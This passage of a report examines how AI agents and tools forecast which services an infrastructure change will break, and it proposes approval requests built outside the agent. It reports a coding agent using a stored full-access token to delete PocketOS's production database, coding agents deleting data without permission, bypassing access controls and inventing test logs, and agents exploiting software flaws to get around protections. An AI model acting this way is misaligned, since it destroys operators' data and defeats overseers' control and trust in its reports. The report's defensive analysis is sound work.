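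Logistic regression, a much simpler and standard method, had the highest F1 on the 90 synthetic changes. It calculates each dependent's risk from a few facts, such as the type of change and the number of steps between the dependent and the changed component. The test systems came from the same generator as the training systems, which may favour a simple formula because the rules behind the damage were also simple. Su and colleagues don't claim that any of their results would apply to very different systems.

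The language models' mistakes mostly involved components with no recorded path to the change in the graph. Across nine trained versions, these components accounted for 96% of the false alarms and 85% of the missed failures. An engineer could therefore use reachability for the recorded dependencies and treat the model's other suggestions as leads to investigate.

### From repeated answers to a decision

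A single answer lists components without indicating how likely each one is to break. The researchers therefore sampled many answers to the same question, allowing some randomness in each, and counted how often each dependent appeared:

risk of a dependent = (answers that include it) / (all answers)

If Storefront appears in 12 of 64 answers, its estimated risk is 12/64, or about 0.19.

The paper assigns a penalty of 0.05 to updating a dependent in advance so that it survives the change, and 0.25 to leaving a service broken. Updating in advance is therefore worthwhile if 0.25 × risk is more than 0.05, that is, if the risk is above 0.2. Storefront falls just short of this threshold with 12 answers and would qualify with 13.

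Sometimes the agent can also pay for a check that reveals whether one dependent will break. If the check costs 0.02, the expected cost of checking first is 0.02 plus 0.05 × risk, since the agent then protects the dependent only if it needs to. These are the options for the shop, with invented risks and an extra service, Reviews:

| Dependent | Risk | Leave it | Protect it | Check first | Cheapest |
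|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.065 | Protect |
| Billing | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.035 | Check |
| Storefront | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.029 | Check |
| Reviews | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.023 | Leave |

At this price, a check is the cheapest option when the risk is between 0.1 and 0.6. Reachability can't help with this choice because it gives every dependent a risk of either 0 or 1.

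The threshold depends on the costs. If an outage cost 100 times as much as preventing it, the shop should protect any dependent with a risk above 0.01. Sixty-four answers are too few to estimate risks that small. A dependent that the model names 1% of the time would be missing from all 64 answers about half the time, and one named just once would already be over the threshold.

More samples also can't correct a mistaken model. They measure how consistently a component appears in the model's answers, so if Billing never appears, its estimate will be zero regardless of the number of samples.

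### When it is cheaper to check everything

Su and colleagues tested plans of this kind on 40 synthetic tasks. Each plan started with 1 point and lost 0.25 for every broken service, 0.05 for every protected dependent, and 0.05 for making the change. Any checks also reduced its score.

| Plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| Protect everything reachable | 0.685 |
| Use the language model's risks | 0.757 |
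| Check every dependent, at 0.02 each | 0.780 |
| Use risks from the simpler supervised method | 0.794 |
| Check every dependent, at 0.01 each | 0.826 |

The language model's plan beat reachability but lost to the simpler method and to both versions of checking everything. Whether checking everything beats the plan depends on the penalty per check. The average task used 4.6 checks at 0.01 each, which took 0.046 off the score. Without that penalty, checking everything would have scored 0.872, so it stays ahead of the language model's plan until the penalty reaches about 0.025 per check, half the penalty for protecting a dependent.

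Using the model to choose which dependents to check worked poorly. At 0.01 per check, this method scored 0.764, far below the 0.826 for checking all of them. It ran only about one check per task, which suggests that the model was often confident when it was wrong.

The forecasts were more useful for deciding when to run a trial of the whole change. Each trial carried a score penalty of 0.05, and running one before every change gave a score of 0.823 after the penalty. Running one only when the forecast seemed to justify it cut the total penalty to a fifth, but decisions were worse on the tasks without a trial, so the score was the same. If the penalty were doubled, the selective approach would score about 0.04 higher than running a trial every time.

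For the shop, the easiest check might be to run Billing once by hand with the DNS record hidden. Checks take much more work when they involve another company's software or a job that can't safely run twice.

The forecasts can also help an agent choose among several ways of making a change. Choices based on reachability broke an average of 1.43 more services than the safest option, compared with 0.59 for the language model and 0.17 for the simpler supervised methods, which again did best. Reachability gives the same list for any two changes to the same item, such as deleting a DNS record and changing how long resolvers keep it.

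A high F1 doesn't guarantee a good choice. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the correct answers until F1 was only 0.213, the corrupted answers still ranked the options slightly better than reachability did. For example, adding the same false alarm to every option lowers a forecast's F1 but doesn't change the order.

### Whether the trained agent broke less

The main experiment used larger models (3 billion parameters) and a different procedure. The agent listed the dependents it thought a change would affect, then chose which ones to protect. It made these choices without repeated sampling or the cost rule.

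| | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: affected dependents it listed | 44.4% | 58.6% |
| Synthetic: services left broken per task | 0.600 | 0.363 |
| Real libraries: affected dependents it listed | 27.6% | 49.9% |
| Real libraries: services left broken per task | 0.387 | 0.309 |

Training reduced the number of broken services by about 40% in the synthetic systems and 20% in the real libraries. The improvement in the synthetic systems appeared in all 12 training runs that used the full data, but the 40 tasks came from only seven systems.

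In the real libraries, training raised the agent's average score from 0.453 to 0.613. Only about 0.02 points of that gain came from breaking fewer services (0.078 fewer). If the scoring was the same as in the synthetic tasks, the other 0.14 came from avoiding unnecessary work, as the trained agent protected nearly three fewer dependents per task.

It also did better than two agents trained to predict their own observations, such as test results. Those agents left 0.499 and 0.447 services broken per synthetic task. They were small re-creations of much larger published models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the originals. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples that don't include the consequences of changes. Some of the improvement might therefore have come from general practice.

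### Agents that had a simulator and didn't benefit

An accurate forecast is useful only if the agent acts on it sensibly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a simulator that they could consult before acting. The models had to solve grid puzzles, navigate rooms and control a robot arm. In these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct.

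On average, six of the models did worse when they had the simulator, one did the same and two did slightly better. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the models to simulate before they acted lowered the average further.

Qian and colleagues found that agents got stuck in loops, kept revising their plans or misread the results. In a second set of tasks, which involved answering questions about images, agents often used a less reliable simulator just to confirm a guess. A plausible simulation could then make an agent more certain of a wrong guess. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. They also found that agents succeeded less often when they used the simulator more, although this may be partly because hard tasks prompt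 more simulations.

None of the tasks involved infrastructure, and the study left out Claude and Gemini because of their cost. Still, it suggests that an agent with access to a dependency graph may not use it well. A fixed cost rule like the one in *Software World Models* avoids part of the problem, because the agent doesn't have to decide what a risk of 0.3 means.

### Larger models on a related task

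In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) tested much larger models than those in *Software World Models* and asked a different question. They gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini the first part of a past edit to a Java program and asked which other parts of the code had to change as a result. The test used 40 edits from 14 open-source projects.

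The median F1 was zero for both models, so each named no correct items on at least half of the edits. GPT-5 scored 0.22 or more on its best quarter of the edits, and 0.40 or more when it could also see the exact lines that changed.

The test was hard because names had to match exactly and the models had to read the code through web searches instead of searching a local copy. In the second version, GPT-5-mini didn't open any of the project's folders for 22 of the 40 edits. A newer agent with a local copy might do far better, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

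*Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) uses language models to filter a list that conventional software makes by following dependencies in the code. The filtering raised precision, but even the best version missed many affected items. In the shop, such a filter could remove Storefront from the list but couldn't add Billing.

### Leaving the long chains to a solver

*Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2026) proposes having a language model translate a network's records into logical rules and leaving a solver, a conventional program that works out what a set of rules implies, to calculate the consequences of a change. A second AI component looks for evidence that contradicts each rule.

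For example, an operator plans to switch off one connection on a central device. The solver infers that video traffic will move to a backup link and lose enough data there to reduce the video quality. Control traffic has no backup link. The rules therefore distinguish a hard dependency (control traffic) from a soft one (video).

In a preliminary comparison on one example, a language model answering in a single attempt handled only a consequence one step away, while the solver followed a chain of 11 steps. This is the closest published test to asking an AI model for the blast radius of an infrastructure change, but one example isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

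The rules have had more testing. The language model wrote 121 of the 128 rules. Together, the rules agreed with 97.4% of the network behaviour that the researchers had held back for testing. Without the component that attacks the rules, agreement fell to 41%. On a network more than twice the size, 118 of the rules worked unchanged.

Both networks were emulations, in which software imitates the devices. The solver also can't account for a connection that is missing from the records.

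### Operations agents with and without a graph

A search of research preprints found no controlled test of how well current frontier models predict which components an infrastructure change will break. It also found no experiment that compared the damage the same operations agent did on the same tasks with and without a dependency graph. Such tests may exist in company reports or other sources the search didn't cover.

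*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to the second. Its system, GuardedAct, uses a language model to propose repairs for a failing application, such as restarting a service. GuardedAct simulates each repair on a simplified copy of the application. To calculate the blast radius, it multiplies each service's share of traffic by its probability of getting worse, then adds up the results for all services within three steps. It sends risky repairs to a person for approval.

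The researchers caused five kinds of fault in a test application, 100 times each:

| | Language model acts directly | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|
| Application recovered | 64.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services harmed by the repair | 25.6% | 5.2% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 35% |

The comparison doesn't show how much the graph alone helped, because GuardedAct also had a simulator, a restricted list of actions and human help. Removing only the blast-radius calculation lowered the recovery rate, but Cai and colleagues don't report how this affected harm to other services. They also assume that the graph is complete, and they describe their language model only as "GPT-4-level".

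The approval rule has a flaw that would matter in practice. GuardedAct divides each repair's blast radius by the largest among the repairs it is considering:

confidence = 1 − (blast radius / largest blast radius) × (1 − reversibility)

Repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically. A restart has a reversibility of 0.1. If its blast radius is 2 and the worst alternative's is 5, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs. If the blast radii are 20 and 50, the score is still 0.64, although the restart would do ten times as much damage.

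In *SREGym* (2026), a set of simulated failures for testing operations agents, one agent has special tools for reading measurements, traces and dependency graphs, and uses them in 15–17% of its actions. Claude Code and Codex have to find the same kind of information themselves, and do so in only 2–3% of their actions. The agents also differ in their models and other tools, so any difference in results could come from those instead.

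Dependency graphs are more common in agents that diagnose failures. *PRAXIS* (2025) and *GALA* (2026) both guide a language model along the graph from a symptom to its probable cause. Following the graph may help the model ignore irrelevant services, but finding the cause of a known failure is different from predicting a failure.

Financial firms have tools that estimate the risk of a proposed change from past changes and incidents (*SENTRY*, 2026; *Learning from Change*, 2026). The shop might postpone deleting the DNS record after seeing a high score, but no one would know from the score to check Billing.

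Other benchmarks test related skills. *LOGIC* (2026) tests how well models predict the impact of changes to aerospace electrical systems. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) tests whether models can correct faulty network settings. It leaves out questions about what would happen if links failed, because the models already struggled to reason about a network in a single state.

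## Agents on live infrastructure: what approval requests show and could show

An estimate of indirect effects can prevent damage only if it reaches someone who can still stop the change. For changes to cloud systems, that person often reads a list of planned changes produced by Terraform, a program from HashiCorp. Engineers write files describing the servers, databases and DNS records they want, and Terraform alters the live system to match.

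### What a Terraform plan lists

Terraform makes a plan before it changes anything. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps:

1. Terraform reads the current state of the objects it already manages.
2. It compares the files with that state and notes any differences.
3. It proposes actions that would make the objects match the files.

By default, `terraform apply` displays the plan and waits for a person to approve it. If an engineer removes auth.example.com from the configuration files, the plan lists one object to destroy. It doesn't include Login, Checkout, Account or Billing, because Terraform won't create, change or destroy any of them.

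Terraform uses its own dependency graph to carry out actions in the right order. The graph's arrows come from references between entries in the same set of files. If Login's entry refers to the record's entry, deleting the record's entry causes an error before any damage occurs. But if Login's settings only contain the text "auth.example.com", the graph has no arrow between the two entries.

A plan is likely to leave out more dependents at a larger company. HashiCorp advises engineers to split large configurations into smaller ones that they can apply separately, which keeps each plan manageable but puts many dependents in other teams' files. Other dependents aren't in Terraform at all. According to HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, Terraform's state file records only the resources Terraform manages, so it would omit a Billing job that someone set up by hand.

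One option limits a plan to chosen objects and everything they depend on, directly or indirectly. Estimating a blast radius requires following the graph in the opposite direction, to the objects that depend on the chosen ones.

### Tools that look for dependents

Several companies sell tools to fill this gap. Overmind advertises its product by saying that Terraform shows what will change but not whether the change will break anything. When an engineer proposes a Terraform change, the tool looks up the affected infrastructure, the applications that rely on it and their health checks. During an early trial, Overmind found over 600,000 AWS resources and 1.7 million dependencies, or nearly three per resource, but these counts don't show how many dependencies it missed.

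Harness's *IaCM Blast Radius Agent* describes a similar check that runs automatically after a Terraform plan. The check gives the plan a risk score and draws a graph of dependent resources for the reviewer to explore before the change goes ahead.

Amazon's DevOps Agent, which investigates incidents, keeps a map of services for its own use. According to AWS, the map draws on configuration data, tags, deployment records, monitoring data and scans of the customer's accounts. AWS also claims that the map can cover Microsoft's cloud and a company's own data centres, and advertises a review of the risks of code changes.

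These feature descriptions don't show how accurate the maps are. A map's quality also depends on the customer's tagging. AWS warns in an article on tagging that when tags are missing or inconsistent, the agent gets a flat list of resources and has to spend time working out how they are related.

### Atlassian deletes 883 sites

In April 2022, Atlassian, the maker of the project-tracking program Jira, wanted to remove an old app from its customers' sites. A site contains all the Atlassian products that a customer uses at one web address. The team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of the app's identifiers (Atlassian, 2022). The deletion API accepted both kinds and didn't warn which kind it was about to delete. A script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, and 775 customers lost access to their products.

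The script's reviewers checked which function it called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. A test in a separate environment couldn't have revealed the mistake, because the identifiers didn't exist there. The engineers first ran the script on only 30 live sites. That run succeeded because someone had collected those 30 identifiers before the misunderstanding, and they were correct.

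Atlassian needed only a simple lookup. An approval request that listed the type of each item would have shown "883 sites, 0 apps", which would probably have stopped the deletion. The lookup had to start from the identifiers in the script, because a search for the app's dependents would have returned a reassuring answer about the wrong item.

A fuller search could also have revealed problems with the recovery. Atlassian's support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use it. The script had also deleted the site administrators' contact details, which made it hard for Atlassian to reach them.

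Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for their sites. The first recovery method had about 70 steps and took 48 hours for each batch of sites. It gave every restored site a new identifier, but many other systems had stored the old one. A later method that kept the old identifiers took about 12 hours. An approval request that mentioned only the backups would have been true but very misleading about how long recovery could take.

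### A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. A coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

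By that account, the agent found an API token on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the user's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume immediately.

A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to restore it. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had announced that grace period eight months earlier, but the grace period didn't cover deletions through the API. Another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee pointed out that the documentation described such deletions as permanent.

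Some widely repeated details of the PocketOS case have weaker support:

| Claim | Source | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| An agent used a stored token to delete a production volume | Railway and PocketOS | Well supported, since both companies agree that the agent deleted it and Railway's API received the command |
| The deletion destroyed the backups too | PocketOS's founder | Contradicted in part: Railway attributes their disappearance to the way its website displayed them, and it recovered the data |
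| The deletion took nine seconds | PocketOS's founder | Plausible, but Railway's account gives no duration |
| The agent was trying to fix something unrelated | Railway | Plausible, but Railway saw the commands sent to its API, not the whole session |
| The agent knew it was breaking safety rules | The agent's written "confession" | Weak, since a model's explanation after the event may not describe what caused its behaviour |

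The founder's claims come from Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* and a copy of the same post, lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote them while the data still seemed lost. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the database or any backups. Railway's account isn't neutral either, because the company was defending its product and promoting newer tools for agents.

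A lookup would have been useful here too. One step in Railway's own records would have supplied most of the "real sense of blast radius" that Abdelwahab says agents lack. Railway's *Backups*, documentation from before the incident, shows that backups belong to a volume and that a volume belongs to a service. A program given the volume's identifier could therefore have reported that the volume held PocketOS's production database and that its backups were attached to it.

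Nobody would have seen the result, because the API didn't require approval. A better approval request would have made a difference only if Railway had refused to delete the volume without approval.

### Delays instead of forecasts

Both companies responded mainly by making deletions reversible for a time (soft deletion), rather than by improving their forecasts. Railway extended its 48-hour grace period to volume deletions made through the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. Atlassian promised soft deletion across its systems and later reported that it had reduced the number of services able to delete anything.

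This is a sensible response, because a grace period helps even when nobody foresaw the damage. But a soft-deleted database is unavailable to customers until someone restores it. And if the shop soft-deleted its DNS record for 48 hours, Billing's monthly run would have only about a 7% chance of falling within that period.

A grace period also covers only certain kinds of deletion. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database's contents asked Railway for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. Railway replied that its safeguards were for volume deletion, and that a command run inside the database was a different situation.

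### Reported failures of coding agents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models narrowed these to 789 possible safety failures, and human reviewers confirmed 547. They rated 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 as high, meaning severe harm that took a lot of work to repair. Together these are 60% of the confirmed failures.

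One report can count under several types of failure:

| Type of failure | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Deleted data, code or system files without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Produced false evidence, such as an invented test log | 53 | 9.7% |
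| Presented unsafe or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

Like published outage reports, these reports over-represent serious failures, so the 60% figure does not mean that most mistakes by agents are severe. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their study can't show how often a task goes wrong. They also don't separate direct from indirect harm, so we can't tell how many of the failures a dependency graph might have prevented.

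The reports suggest what a reviewer needs to know. One agent relied on an eight-day-old file when it proposed replacing a working production system, so the age of the evidence matters. Another set up an unnecessarily expensive database, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The last three rows of the table total 189 false or unsupported reports, although some incidents may appear in more than one row. Such reports are a strong reason to be cautious about a risk estimate that an agent writes itself.

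### Two requests to delete auth.example.com

An agent working for the shop might send this request:

> Delete the DNS record auth.example.com. Login will no longer be able to look up this name. Terraform plan: 0 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.

The request is accurate, and it names Login, which the plan omits. A reviewer who doesn't know what Login does, or who assumes the agent has checked, might still approve it.

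A request that included the indirect effects could begin with the same text and add the following table, in which all the evidence is invented:

| Service | Path to the record | Evidence and its age | Estimated risk | When failures would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Login → record | Lookup in the resolver's log, 2 minutes ago | Nearly 1 | Within 60 minutes, or later if connections stay open |
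| Checkout | Checkout → Login → record | Traces from the past 14 days; it failed in 180 of 200 Login failures | 0.9, rising as saved sessions expire | Soon after Login fails |
| Account | Account → Login → record | Traces from the past 14 days | 0.9, assumed to match Checkout | Soon after Login fails |
| Storefront | Storefront → Checkout → Login → record | Fault injection 40 days ago; pages loaded without a working "buy" button | 0.18 that pages fail, but sales stop with Checkout | Soon after Checkout fails |
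| Billing | Billing → record (unconfirmed) | Name found today in a configuration file last edited three years ago | Unknown | At its next run, in 11 days |

It would also need some information about the change as a whole:

- **Time to undo:** Restoring the record from a saved copy takes two minutes. Some resolvers will keep returning "no such name" for up to 15 minutes after that. The DNS provider's control panel doesn't use Login, so engineers can still reach it.
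- **Not covered:** The search did not include jobs that last ran more than 14 days ago unless their configuration contains the name. It also left out names that programs assemble while running, mobile apps and other companies' systems.
- **Suggested check:** Run Billing by hand with the name hidden from it.

A reviewer would almost certainly reject this request, or at least ask for a way to keep Login working before approving it. If Login had already moved to another name, only the Billing row would remain. That row has the weakest evidence in the table, but it would then be the most useful one, because the reviewer could learn from it whom to ask and by when.

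"Unknown" is better for Billing than a made-up number such as 0.3, which would suggest that somebody had measured it. The file may be outdated, or Billing may read it every month, and nothing in the request shows which.

This request is harder to produce than it may look, because it combines a resolver's log, traces, a search of configuration files and the result of an old experiment. A company with only traces could fill in little more than the dependencies among its services. The risk figures are also limited by the methods used to produce them, including the modest accuracy of AI predictions in published tests.

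### When the search finds nothing

A reviewer may read "no dependents found" as "no dependents exist". Suppose engineers propose to delete 1,000 old DNS records, of which 200 are still in use, and a search finds dependents for 140 of them. It finds none for the other 860, but 60 of those are in use. An empty result therefore lowers the chance that a record is in use from 20% to about 7%.

The search could lead to more outages if engineers stop asking other teams before they delete records. Suppose that asking caught 80% of the records in use and let 40 mistakes through, while the search alone lets 60 through. Using both would let only about 12 through if the two methods miss records independently. The real number would probably be higher than 12, since a forgotten job is easy for both people and software to miss.

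More careful wording, such as "No dependents found in 14 days of traces", is harder to misread, particularly if the next line lists what the search didn't cover. But someone who approves dozens of requests a day will eventually stop reading that line. It is safer to have a rule for empty results, such as requiring that connections first go through a logging relay for five weeks.

### Lists that nobody will read

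Meta's credential vault had 14,084 direct dependents, too many for anyone to review. A reviewer who faces such a list will either approve the change without reading it or reject every change that comes with a long list.

Grouping solves much of this problem. A one-line count by type would have shown Atlassian's reviewers the error without their having to read 883 identifiers. For the shop, the request could list the services with the highest expected losses first, then those whose failures would appear late or be hard to reverse. Unconfirmed dependents need their own group, because a ranking by risk would otherwise push Billing to the bottom.

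Most lists should be much shorter than the vault's, since the median service at Meta had only four direct dependents. When a list has thousands of entries, that alone is a good reason to require a gradual change and a second reviewer. Companies can save the long form for deletions and other changes that are hard to undo, so that people don't have to read a table every time an agent restarts a test server.

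### Who should run the search

An agent trying to finish a task is a poor judge of whether it should be allowed to proceed. Even without any intent to deceive, it may search too narrowly for dependents, misread the results, or leave out one that would delay approval. If it wrongly treats a record as unused, the same error can lead it both to request the deletion and to forecast that nothing will break.

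The best answer is to run the graph query outside the agent:

1. The agent submits the exact command it wants to run and its reason.
2. A separate program reads the identifiers in the command, looks up what each refers to and searches for dependents.
3. The program adds the results to the request. The agent can add comments or further suspected dependents, but it can't remove anything.
4. After a person approves the request, the program repeats the search. If the results have changed, it asks again.
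5. The program, which alone holds the necessary credentials, runs the approved command.

Step 2 would have caught Atlassian's mistake, since it uses the actual identifiers. Step 4 is necessary because the system may change while the request waits. HashiCorp similarly advises rechecking a Terraform plan before applying it, and Terraform can save a plan so that it later carries out the actions a person reviewed. Step 5 would have prevented the PocketOS deletion from going ahead unseen, if there was no other usable token on the developer's computer.

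Railway now recommends a connection for agents that offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk. The fixed set limits the kinds of command an agent can send, but if one of them is deletion, the agent can still delete the wrong volume. Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" therefore goes too far.

The separate program can read the target of a simple deletion command, but it may be unable to work out what a long script will do, so it should reject commands it can't analyse. It also needs to build the graph from sources that the agent can't edit. If an agent can change the tags or configuration files used to build the graph, it could accidentally remove an arrow and then receive approval because the arrow is missing.

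### Failures that people wouldn't expect

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) gives a reason to expect trouble even with an independent search. Hochstein, a co-author of the Netflix paper on fault injection, responds to a proposal that agents should handle incidents first and call a person only when they get stuck. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries that in a complex incident the agents might not recognise that they are stuck and might make the system worse by trying to repair it. The people who then join would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

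Hochstein also argues that better models won't necessarily be easier to predict. His main example is a set of security incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around protections. A colleague who did that to finish a task would seem unreasonable. The example shows that an agent may take a route nobody thought to block. It can't establish how often such failures will happen, and Hochstein doesn't give an estimate.

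A dependency graph helps with part of this problem, because a search that starts from the command predicts its effects without having to anticipate the agent's reasoning. Although the PocketOS agent's choice was surprising, its consequences were ordinary, since deleting a database's storage takes the database offline no matter who does it.

The graph is much less useful for a series of repairs during an incident. If the session store is already down, Checkout may need Login for every payment, so restarting Login is more dangerous than it appears from the usual graph. The restart may cause a burst of retries, and the agent may respond with another change. Each change could pass its own check, and the changes together could still cause an outage.

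Companies can instead limit how much an agent does before a person gets involved. They could let it make one easily reversible repair on its own, then require approval for anything further if the system doesn't recover. The approval request should list every change the agent has already made, with the times, so that the reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct them. Requiring approval will sometimes delay a second repair that would have worked.

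The program that holds the agents' credentials can also let people stop all the agents at once from one place, which would prevent the struggle that Hochstein describes. Engineers would then need that program during an outage, so they should check that they can still sign in to it when Login is down.
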